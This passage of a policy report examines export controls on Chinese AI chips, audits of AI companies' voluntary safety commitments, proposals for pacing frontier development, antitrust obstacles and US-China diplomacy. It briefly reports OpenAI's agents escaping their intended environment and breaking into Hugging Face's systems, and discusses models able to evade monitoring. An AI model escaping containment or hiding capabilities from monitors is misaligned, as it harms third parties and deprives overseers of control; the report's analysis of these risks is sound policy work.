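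Felbermayr and colleagues note in their review of the research that threats work better when the demand is clear and precise. The chip controls of October 2022 did not specify any change in Chinese conduct that would end them, so China could not have avoided them by complying. The same review reports that sanctions work less well when the issue is important to the target, when the two sides expect further conflict, and when the target is less democratic. All three conditions would apply to a demand that China slow its AI development.

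In the cases Morgan and colleagues studied, targets gave in to sanctions 51 per cent of the time when several countries imposed them, compared with 31 per cent when only one did. Some of this difference may arise because countries join together more readily when the target is weak or its conduct is widely condemned.

### How sanctions lose force

Suppose a country buys 100 machines a year from a foreign supplier at $10 each, and the supplier earns a $4 profit on each. The supplier's government then bans the sales, so the country buys 50 machines a year from other foreign sellers and makes the other 50 itself. The other sellers' price, p, falls as more of them enter the market.

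Local production starts at $20 per machine. Manufacturing costs often fall by a steady percentage each time a factory's total output doubles, and here they fall by 20 per cent. If Q is the total number of machines the country has made so far, its unit cost is

c = 20 × 0.8^log₂(Q/50)

and the ban costs it this much a year:

L = 50(c − 10) + 50(p − 10)

| Year | Local unit cost | Other sellers' price | Target's yearly loss | Sender's yearly loss |
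|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $16.00 | $800 | $400 |
| 2 | $16.00 | $12.00 | $400 | $400 |
| 4 | $12.80 | $11.00 | $190 | $400 |
| 8 | $10.24 | $10.50 | $37 | $400 |

The ban at first hurts the target twice as much as the sender, but by year 8 it hurts the target less than a tenth as much.

Two changes would keep the ban costly for the target. If the other sellers joined the ban and the target could not get the tools to reduce its costs, it would have to make all 100 machines at $20 each and lose $1,000 every year. If the technology kept improving, so that the original supplier's price fell to $5 by year 8 while the other figures stayed the same, the target would lose $537 that year instead of $37. Both changes resemble conditions in advanced chips, where the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking tools and Nvidia's products improve quickly.

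Real economies adapt in this way. China and India bought about 75 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26 per cent in 2021. Iran's output in some agricultural sectors rose by up to 30 per cent under trade sanctions. But Felbermayr and colleagues also find that the damage to targets is often large and can persist after the sanctions end, so adaptation rarely removes all of it.

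Success rates cannot show whether sanctions weaken with age. Suppose governments impose 100 sanctions, 40 targets give in during the first year, and each of the other 60 has a 5 per cent chance of giving in each year. The success rate would fall from 43 per cent in the first year to 5 per cent in the second, although the pressure on each target had not changed. *The global sanctions data base*, an earlier paper on the same database, found that success rates rose until 1995 and then fell, but this finding also needs caution because recent sanctions have had less time to succeed.

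The sender's constant loss is the most doubtful part of the example. Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions usually cost senders little and only for a short time, mainly because large countries tend to impose them on small ones. But China is large, and its purchases matter a great deal to some American technology companies.

### The cost to American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured that cost over the three years before and after Washington placed Chinese companies on export control lists. It compared the listed companies' American suppliers with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

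The affected companies' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent relative to the others. Their shares lost 2.5 per cent in the 20 trading days after a listing, an average of $857 million per company and about $130 billion in total for the 156 companies. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, possibly because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Within three years they had not found enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones.

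The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States sold more, especially those in US-allied countries. This matches the target's side of the example, although the number of suppliers does not show whether the replacements were as good.

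These results may be biased, mainly because the US government did not choose the listed companies at random and many listings coincided with the US-China trade war. Comparing only companies that export to China reduces this problem. The revenue estimate also excludes 17 suppliers whose share prices fell more in response to a later listing than to the first. Leaving them out could exaggerate the average loss, though Crosignani and colleagues report similar but less precise results when they include them. Three years is too short to establish that the losses are permanent.

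The evidence so far does not support critics' warning that sales lost to export controls will leave American companies with less money for research. The suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared thirty chip companies' research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after controls and found no negative effect, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). However, the two years after the 2022 controls included a boom in demand for AI chips, which could have hidden a loss.

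### Research in the targeted companies

Export controls can push a target to invent replacements or cut it off from the knowledge it needs to innovate. Studies of Chinese companies have found both effects.

The strongest evidence of a push comes from a 2007 rule that restricted American exports with possible military uses in China. The draft covered 77 product categories, but Washington removed 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the 59 controlled products with companies that had imported only the 18 removed ones. Its data cover about 10,000 companies and run to 2013.

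| Outcome for companies that had imported controlled products | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of those products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Unlike in the worked example, other foreign sellers therefore did not fill the gap, and companies did more research while selling slightly less. The US government had chosen which products to remove partly for their limited military importance, so the two groups of companies might have developed differently anyway. When Liu and colleagues matched each company with a very similar one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

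They also report that patents related to the controlled products more than quadrupled among Chinese suppliers of those products. The increase was small in absolute terms, because the average supplier had filed only about 0.02 such patents a year. The study identifies suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. Some firms may have become suppliers because they had developed a replacement, which would inflate the result.

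*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), suggests the opposite. It matched Chinese companies on the Entity List with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent records. Of 182 listed companies, it used those added from 2013 onwards. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or 14.0 per cent after adjusting for how often other patents cited them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

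The results may conflict because the policies differed. The 2007 rule mainly denied companies products, which they could try to replace, while the Entity List also disrupted their work with American researchers, whose knowledge was harder to replace. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply knowledge to the sanctioned ones, which fits the earlier study's result for suppliers. But companies on the Entity List may also have started to keep more of their inventions secret, in which case patent counts would exaggerate the decline in invention.

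Studies of research budgets disagree as well. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies using data from 2015 to 2022 and found that listing did not increase research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity among publicly traded manufacturers rose by 16.58 per cent in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. If intensity means research spending divided by sales, as it usually does, a company with an unchanged research budget and a 14 per cent fall in sales would show about the same increase.

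*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields before and after American restrictions and finds that Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent relative to those at the European and world patent offices. The paper suggests that Chinese companies that depended on the American market had less incentive to innovate as it shrank, so they filed fewer patents in all foreign markets. Some companies may instead have invented as much as before but sought fewer patents in a country where they expected to sell less.

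Strong evidence shows that controls change where targeted companies buy and what they research, but it does not establish whether controls speed up or slow down Chinese innovation overall. No study here measures how well the resulting products perform, which matters more for AI than the number of patents.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

The closest precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, a committee that the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from communist countries. The aim was to slow those countries down. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each member enforced them itself. In Pape's terms, this was a strategic embargo and not a sanction, because the Soviet Union could not end it by meeting a demand.

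The Soviet Union responded to export controls by copying, stealing and illegally buying Western technology. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its next series. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg violated export controls by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

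Soviet computers remained well behind American ones until the end of the Cold War, so CoCom probably achieved some delay. The length of that delay is hard to estimate because central planning also discouraged Soviet factories from developing new products. CoCom had two advantages over a unilateral ban. Most of the advanced producers belonged to it, and the technology kept improving.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties in 1972, 1987 and 1991, while CoCom's export controls were in force. None of the treaties offered relief from the controls in return. The Cold War record therefore shows that arms control can coexist with technology denial, but it is not evidence that one leads to the other.

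### American satellites and foreign suppliers

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed shortly after launch. American companies helped investigate the crash, and a congressional inquiry later concluded that they had given China information useful for missiles. Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, starting in 1999. The main aim was again to deny China technology and slow its progress.

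The rules achieved their narrow aim of keeping American satellites off Chinese rockets. But they also applied to sales to allies, so European manufacturers could use the absence of controlled American parts as a selling point. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space marketed such satellites, and China launched some of them. China also built its own communications satellites and launched one for Nigeria in 2007. The rules also could not undo what Chinese engineers had already learned from the crash investigation.

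American satellite manufacturers lost market share in these years and blamed the export rules. The size of the effect is uncertain because telecommunications slumped after 2000 and European governments supported their own industry. Replacing American parts was harder than expected. Thales stopped advertising its satellites as free of controlled parts after some components turned out to be covered by the rules. In 2013 a new law allowed the president to relax the rules for most countries but kept the ban on exports to China.

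### Russia's access to chips

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned most exports of advanced chips to Russia. They wanted to punish the invasion, weaken the Russian arms industry and press Moscow to stop the war. The last aim was the least realistic, and Russia was still fighting three years later. Felbermayr and colleagues report that scholars in 2022 almost unanimously expected sanctions to do serious economic damage but not to make Russia leave Ukraine.

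The effort to weaken Russia's arms industry had more success, though less than its planners wanted. TSMC stopped making chips for Russian chip designers, and Russia had no factory that could replace it. But traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere sent Western chips on to Russia, and Ukrainian investigators kept finding them in Russian missiles and drones. A missile needs only a few chips, often old and widely sold ones. Smuggling enough new chips for a large AI data centre is much harder.

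Trade data show a similar shift towards other partners. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) find in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that the sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them, but by relatively little on average. Barriers to trade between Russia and China, India and Turkey fell sharply, perhaps by enough to leave Russia better off overall. That estimate covers all trade, including oil, so it does not mean that Russia replaced the chips it lost. Stricter enforcement in other countries would do more against Russia than against China in the long run, because Russia mostly found new sellers while China is building its own factories.

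### Weakening a rival and winning its agreement

A government cannot use the same control both to gain a target's cooperation and to delay it, because gaining cooperation means offering to lift the control in return for something, and delay requires keeping it even if the target behaves well.

The worked example shows why the timing of an offer matters. Lifting the ban is worth $800 a year to the target in year 1 but only $190 in year 4. If the restraint the sender wants would cost the target $300 a year, the target would accept the exchange in the first two years but refuse it in the fourth. The sender still loses $400 a year, so it may become more willing to make a deal just when its offer is worth less to the target.

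The United States and China made an exchange of this kind in their 2025 truce, when the United States suspended its new restrictions on subsidiaries of listed firms and China suspended its new controls on rare earths. The new restrictions had bargaining value, but each government used its own to get the other's suspended rather than to obtain limits on AI. When the United States later allowed sales of the H200, China kept most of the chips out to protect its own industry. An offer to relax the older chip controls might therefore win little Chinese restraint now, unless it also covered the chipmaking tools and memory that China still struggles to replace.

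## Audits of voluntary commitments by AI companies

A company that makes a voluntary commitment limits itself instead of putting pressure on a rival. AI companies have made such commitments to governments since 2023, and researchers have graded how well the companies kept some of them. Most of the commitments concern testing, security and disclosure. Very few concern speed, and one leading developer has already withdrawn a commitment of that kind because of competition.

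### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, none of them Chinese.

The signatories promised to test their models for dangers such as helping with biological weapons, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

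As Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others then available. A company that stayed behind the leaders had therefore promised very little. The September text instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at and after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further because they include a promise to stop. Each signatory sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains what it will do if a model reaches them. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise does not depend on what anyone else does, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

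Twenty companies signed, including three from China (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published the safety framework they had promised: all three Chinese signatories and five of the 17 others. Three companies are too few to show that Chinese developers keep such promises less often, but their record gave American companies no evidence of Chinese restraint.

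### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues graded companies on the White House commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 indicators (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13 per cent).

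The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent. All six also signed in the first round and are among the largest developers, so it is unclear from the scores whether membership, early signing or size made the difference. Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study period.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, or 8 of a possible 48 points in total. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8 points, and the other 11 companies scored zero. Of the eight commitments, this one may matter most to rival governments, because a state that steals a model's weights can run the model without training it.

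Public documents are also weaker evidence for this commitment than for any other. A company with good defences has reason not to describe them, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some signatories build few models of their own and have little to protect. A score of zero can therefore reflect poor security, secrecy or a commitment that hardly applied to the company.

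The method can also produce scores that are too generous, because a company's own statement was enough to earn a point and Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. The scores cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company might have tested its models even if the White House had never asked.

A newer audit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, grades what companies have promised rather than what they have done. It uses 65 weighted criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. The median score is about 18 per cent.

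A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. At least one company already follows each of those practices, so competition does not rule out any one of them. Adopting all of them at once might still be a greater burden than any company will accept while others do less.

Stelling and colleagues also find many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) examines one remedy, in which outside reviewers assess whether a company follows its own framework. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

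### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that reached a dangerous threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor quoted an executive as explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen. By this account, Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, which is how a race dynamic works. Few leading developers have stated this reasoning so plainly in writing. But the account is the company's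 own, and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the freedom to keep training.

The earlier promise was less absolute than Anthropic now makes it sound. A footnote in the March 2025 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every developer should take. The table shows three of the four thresholds.

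| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on the likeliest threats | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, including those who try to steal the model |
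| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test the models' behaviour | Make the case even for state-backed attackers and for insiders up to the chief executive |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some of them conclude that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

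Anthropic replies in the policy that it always intended the document to change. This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it makes the promise less useful to others, because a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know that Anthropic will still be holding back next year.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some voluntary commitments depend on what competitors do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own use of them may depend on whether others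 adopt similar ones.

These clauses would make poor threats, although they resemble retaliation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Retaliation deters cheating when it hurts the cheater. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards after a rival had done so, most of the additional danger would fall on the public. The rival would lose little and might even be glad that it was no longer the only company with weaker safeguards.

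Anthropic has also committed to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is closer to the promise a hunter would make in a stag hunt, and it has the same weakness. If two companies each promise to adopt a safeguard once they are confident that the other has, both can keep their promises forever without adopting it. One company has to adopt the safeguard first, or a third party has to make both adopt it together.

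A promise is more likely to support reciprocity if rivals can see the promised act and know how it depends on their own conduct. Breaking the promise should also have consequences for the company that made it, and rivals should learn of the breach in time to respond.

| Promise | Can rivals see it? | Does it depend on them? | Cost of a breach | Could they respond in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: stop if safeguards are not enough | Only if the company publishes its thresholds and test results | No | Mainly reputation | Unlikely, because much development is secret |
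| Anthropic: its own plans | Partly, through published risk reports | No | Mainly reputation | Only after the next report |
| Anthropic: recommendations for the industry | Partly | Yes, it does more if they do | None until the condition is met | Only with good monitoring |
| OpenAI: safeguards for high-risk systems | Partly | Yes, it may do less if they do | Mainly reputation | For released models, but not for internal ones |
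| Google DeepMind: industry-wide safeguards | Partly | Yes, it may do less if they do | Mainly reputation | For released models, but not for internal ones |

The last column is the hardest to improve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a company that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival notices, and these policies don't require a company to show its competitors an unreleased AI model.

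### Moves towards joint restraint in 2026

The tools that employees requested in their letter of 28 July could help with that problem. The signatories wanted several countries to work on the tools together and to include tools for governance, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter later reached 1,324 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the signatories.

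By September, Axios reported, Pachocki was writing that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development as a result.

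When Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised within hours to match Anthropic's offer of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support. Altman's promise is easier to test than Musk's statement, which committed him to nothing, because evaluators can report whether they got the access.

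Such access allowed METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to examine internal evidence of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

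Competition limits what the public can check, but an evaluator can partly solve this problem by seeing the evidence and reporting only whether the company kept its promise. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which matters because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these. The compute breakdown would be especially useful to a rival, because a company that secretly resumed a race would have to move compute into training.

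Companies have also slowed down unilaterally. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

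These cases count against the strongest version of the race explanation, in which no company ever slows down unless its rivals do. However, both were short, and both responded to a specific danger that could have harmed the company itself. Anthropic's decision also concerned the general release of advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that delays a release can continue its research, and its rivals then know less about what it can do.

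### How to measure a limit

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but they would need evidence of sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. It did not propose a level for that limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the proposal would set conditions on progress rather than stop it.

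Pachocki had already suggested a yardstick. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he wants companies to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a test text has N pieces, and that the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next at position i. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

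and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one eighth has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. It is as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely options. A better model that gives each correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A limit would forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until their safeguards were ready.

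Perplexity falls when a developer finds a way to get more out of each chip, so it reflects efficiency gains that a limit on compute would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but is not sure that it is the right measure for pacing.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and acting as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the first stage.

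凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples of how loss can fail to track capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. His third objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

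He would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies are closer to agreement than the list of objections suggests. They still have to agree on which other measurements to use, and the ability to evade monitoring is hard to test if a model can hide it.

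Pachocki published OpenAI's losses even though competitors would learn where the company stood, and about two weeks later Kaplan published Anthropic's in return. Publishing the figures did not slow either company down, but each company can compare the other's later reports with them, provided someone can check that the reports are honest.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agree with each other to slow AI development could break competition law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without weighing its benefits. Safety is a weak defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Courts are more lenient towards technical standards, so agreeing on common tests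 is legally safer than agreeing to limit the pace of development.

In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Competitors are allowed to make the same decision independently but not to agree on it with each other. It is hard to say whether a chief executive who publicly promises to match a rival has made such an agreement.

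Antitrust law is a particular problem for reciprocal commitments, in which each company makes its restraint depend on the other's, because a plaintiff could present the exchange of promises as an illegal agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that developers could adopt "individually", which carries less legal risk but binds nobody. Under American law, a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages, so companies could pay more for keeping a joint promise to slow down than for breaking it.

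Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver for talks on pacing, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, consumers could still sue, so full protection would need an act of Congress. President Trump has rejected pacing, so his administration is unlikely to help for now. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that no European authority grants such waivers. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and now offers at most informal guidance.

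In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position gains if everyone stops where they are.

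These critics have a good case against a private agreement among companies on how fast to develop AI, because outsiders could not easily tell it from a cartel. Their case is weaker against limits that a legislature sets for every developer and a public body enforces. Such limits could still favour large companies that can afford to comply, but those companies would not have written them alone.

### From promises to law

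Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that they spread good practice and give lawmakers something to build on. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's account of how good practice can spread. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly to please their new employer.

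The spread of safety frameworks supports the argument better than Amodei's anecdote does. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and 12 companies had one by the end of 2025. Their low scores show that companies can copy the form of a promise much more easily than its substance.

Lawmakers have since adopted parts of these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The original promises carried no legal penalty, but this one is small for a company competing for billions. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

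A law that enforces whatever a company promises also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the requirements of SB 53 in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". It can therefore be ambitious in one document and careful in the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for federal rules that would give companies less discretion. His proposals include compulsory audits, evaluators inside every leading developer and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control. States could still set stricter rules.

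The European Union has borrowed more from the voluntary commitments than California has. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. The code repeats the central idea of the Seoul commitments, that a company may continue to develop or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for that judgement, but the European Commission can demand its reasons and can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

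OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so it can bind both American and Chinese companies without either having to trust the other. It has much less power over a model that a company in California or Beijing keeps for its own research.

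## The record of AI summits and US-China talks

No single legislature can regulate every frontier developer, so limiting both American and Chinese companies would require an agreement between the two governments. Both governments have endorsed statements about AI since 2023. How much such a statement can restrain a government depends on who signed it, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens to a government that ignores it.

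### Four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more summits followed.

| Declaration | United States | China | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Study the risks together and keep meeting |
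| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Widen access to AI and study its effects on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Cooperate voluntarily to spread the benefits of AI |

None of these texts provides for inspectors or penalties. The Seoul ministers' statement came closest to setting a limit, because governments could have used shared thresholds to judge when a model was too dangerous. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement, and the Paris summit nine months later produced no thresholds.

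The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, while Britain thought the declaration did not address national security enough. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries signed, including the United States, China and Britain. That declaration created no global governance of AI, so the United States could sign it even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected such governance.

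The summits achieved more through the institutions they encouraged. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, a network of government safety institutes formed in the 18 months after Bletchley and was linked to the leading developers, so that the institutes could test whether models help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The essay also gives a first-hand account of a closed meeting in Paris where China introduced its own network of safety organisations. Governments can therefore learn about the risks without agreeing on limits, although China was not a founding member of the international network.

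### Pledges on military AI

Governments have held a separate series of summits on military AI, and the United States has promoted its own declaration. The summit texts and the US declaration are also voluntary.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
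| Pathways to action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

More than 50 countries support the American declaration. They say they will test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But each government judges its own compliance.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed its voluntary text. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. This explains why governments avoid binding limits better than why they refused this text, which they could have endorsed and then ignored. The United States had endorsed a similar text in 2024 under a different president, although it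 faced the same rivals then.

More than 120 countries want a binding treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks. But the main negotiations take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons, where a single country can block a decision. Governments have been holding discussions there since 2014, and by the end of 2025 they had 11 non-binding principles and a working draft, but no treaty.

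China says it supports a ban, but it has proposed a very narrow definition of the weapons to prohibit. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once it had started. Few armed forces would want a weapon like that, so most would give up little under the ban.

### US-China talks before September 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. According to the Chinese account, China's delegation protested against American restrictions on the country's AI industry. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

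In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' accounts recorded the agreement. Two months earlier, China had refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which also called for human control over nuclear weapons. China may therefore have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or to joining a text that other countries had drafted.

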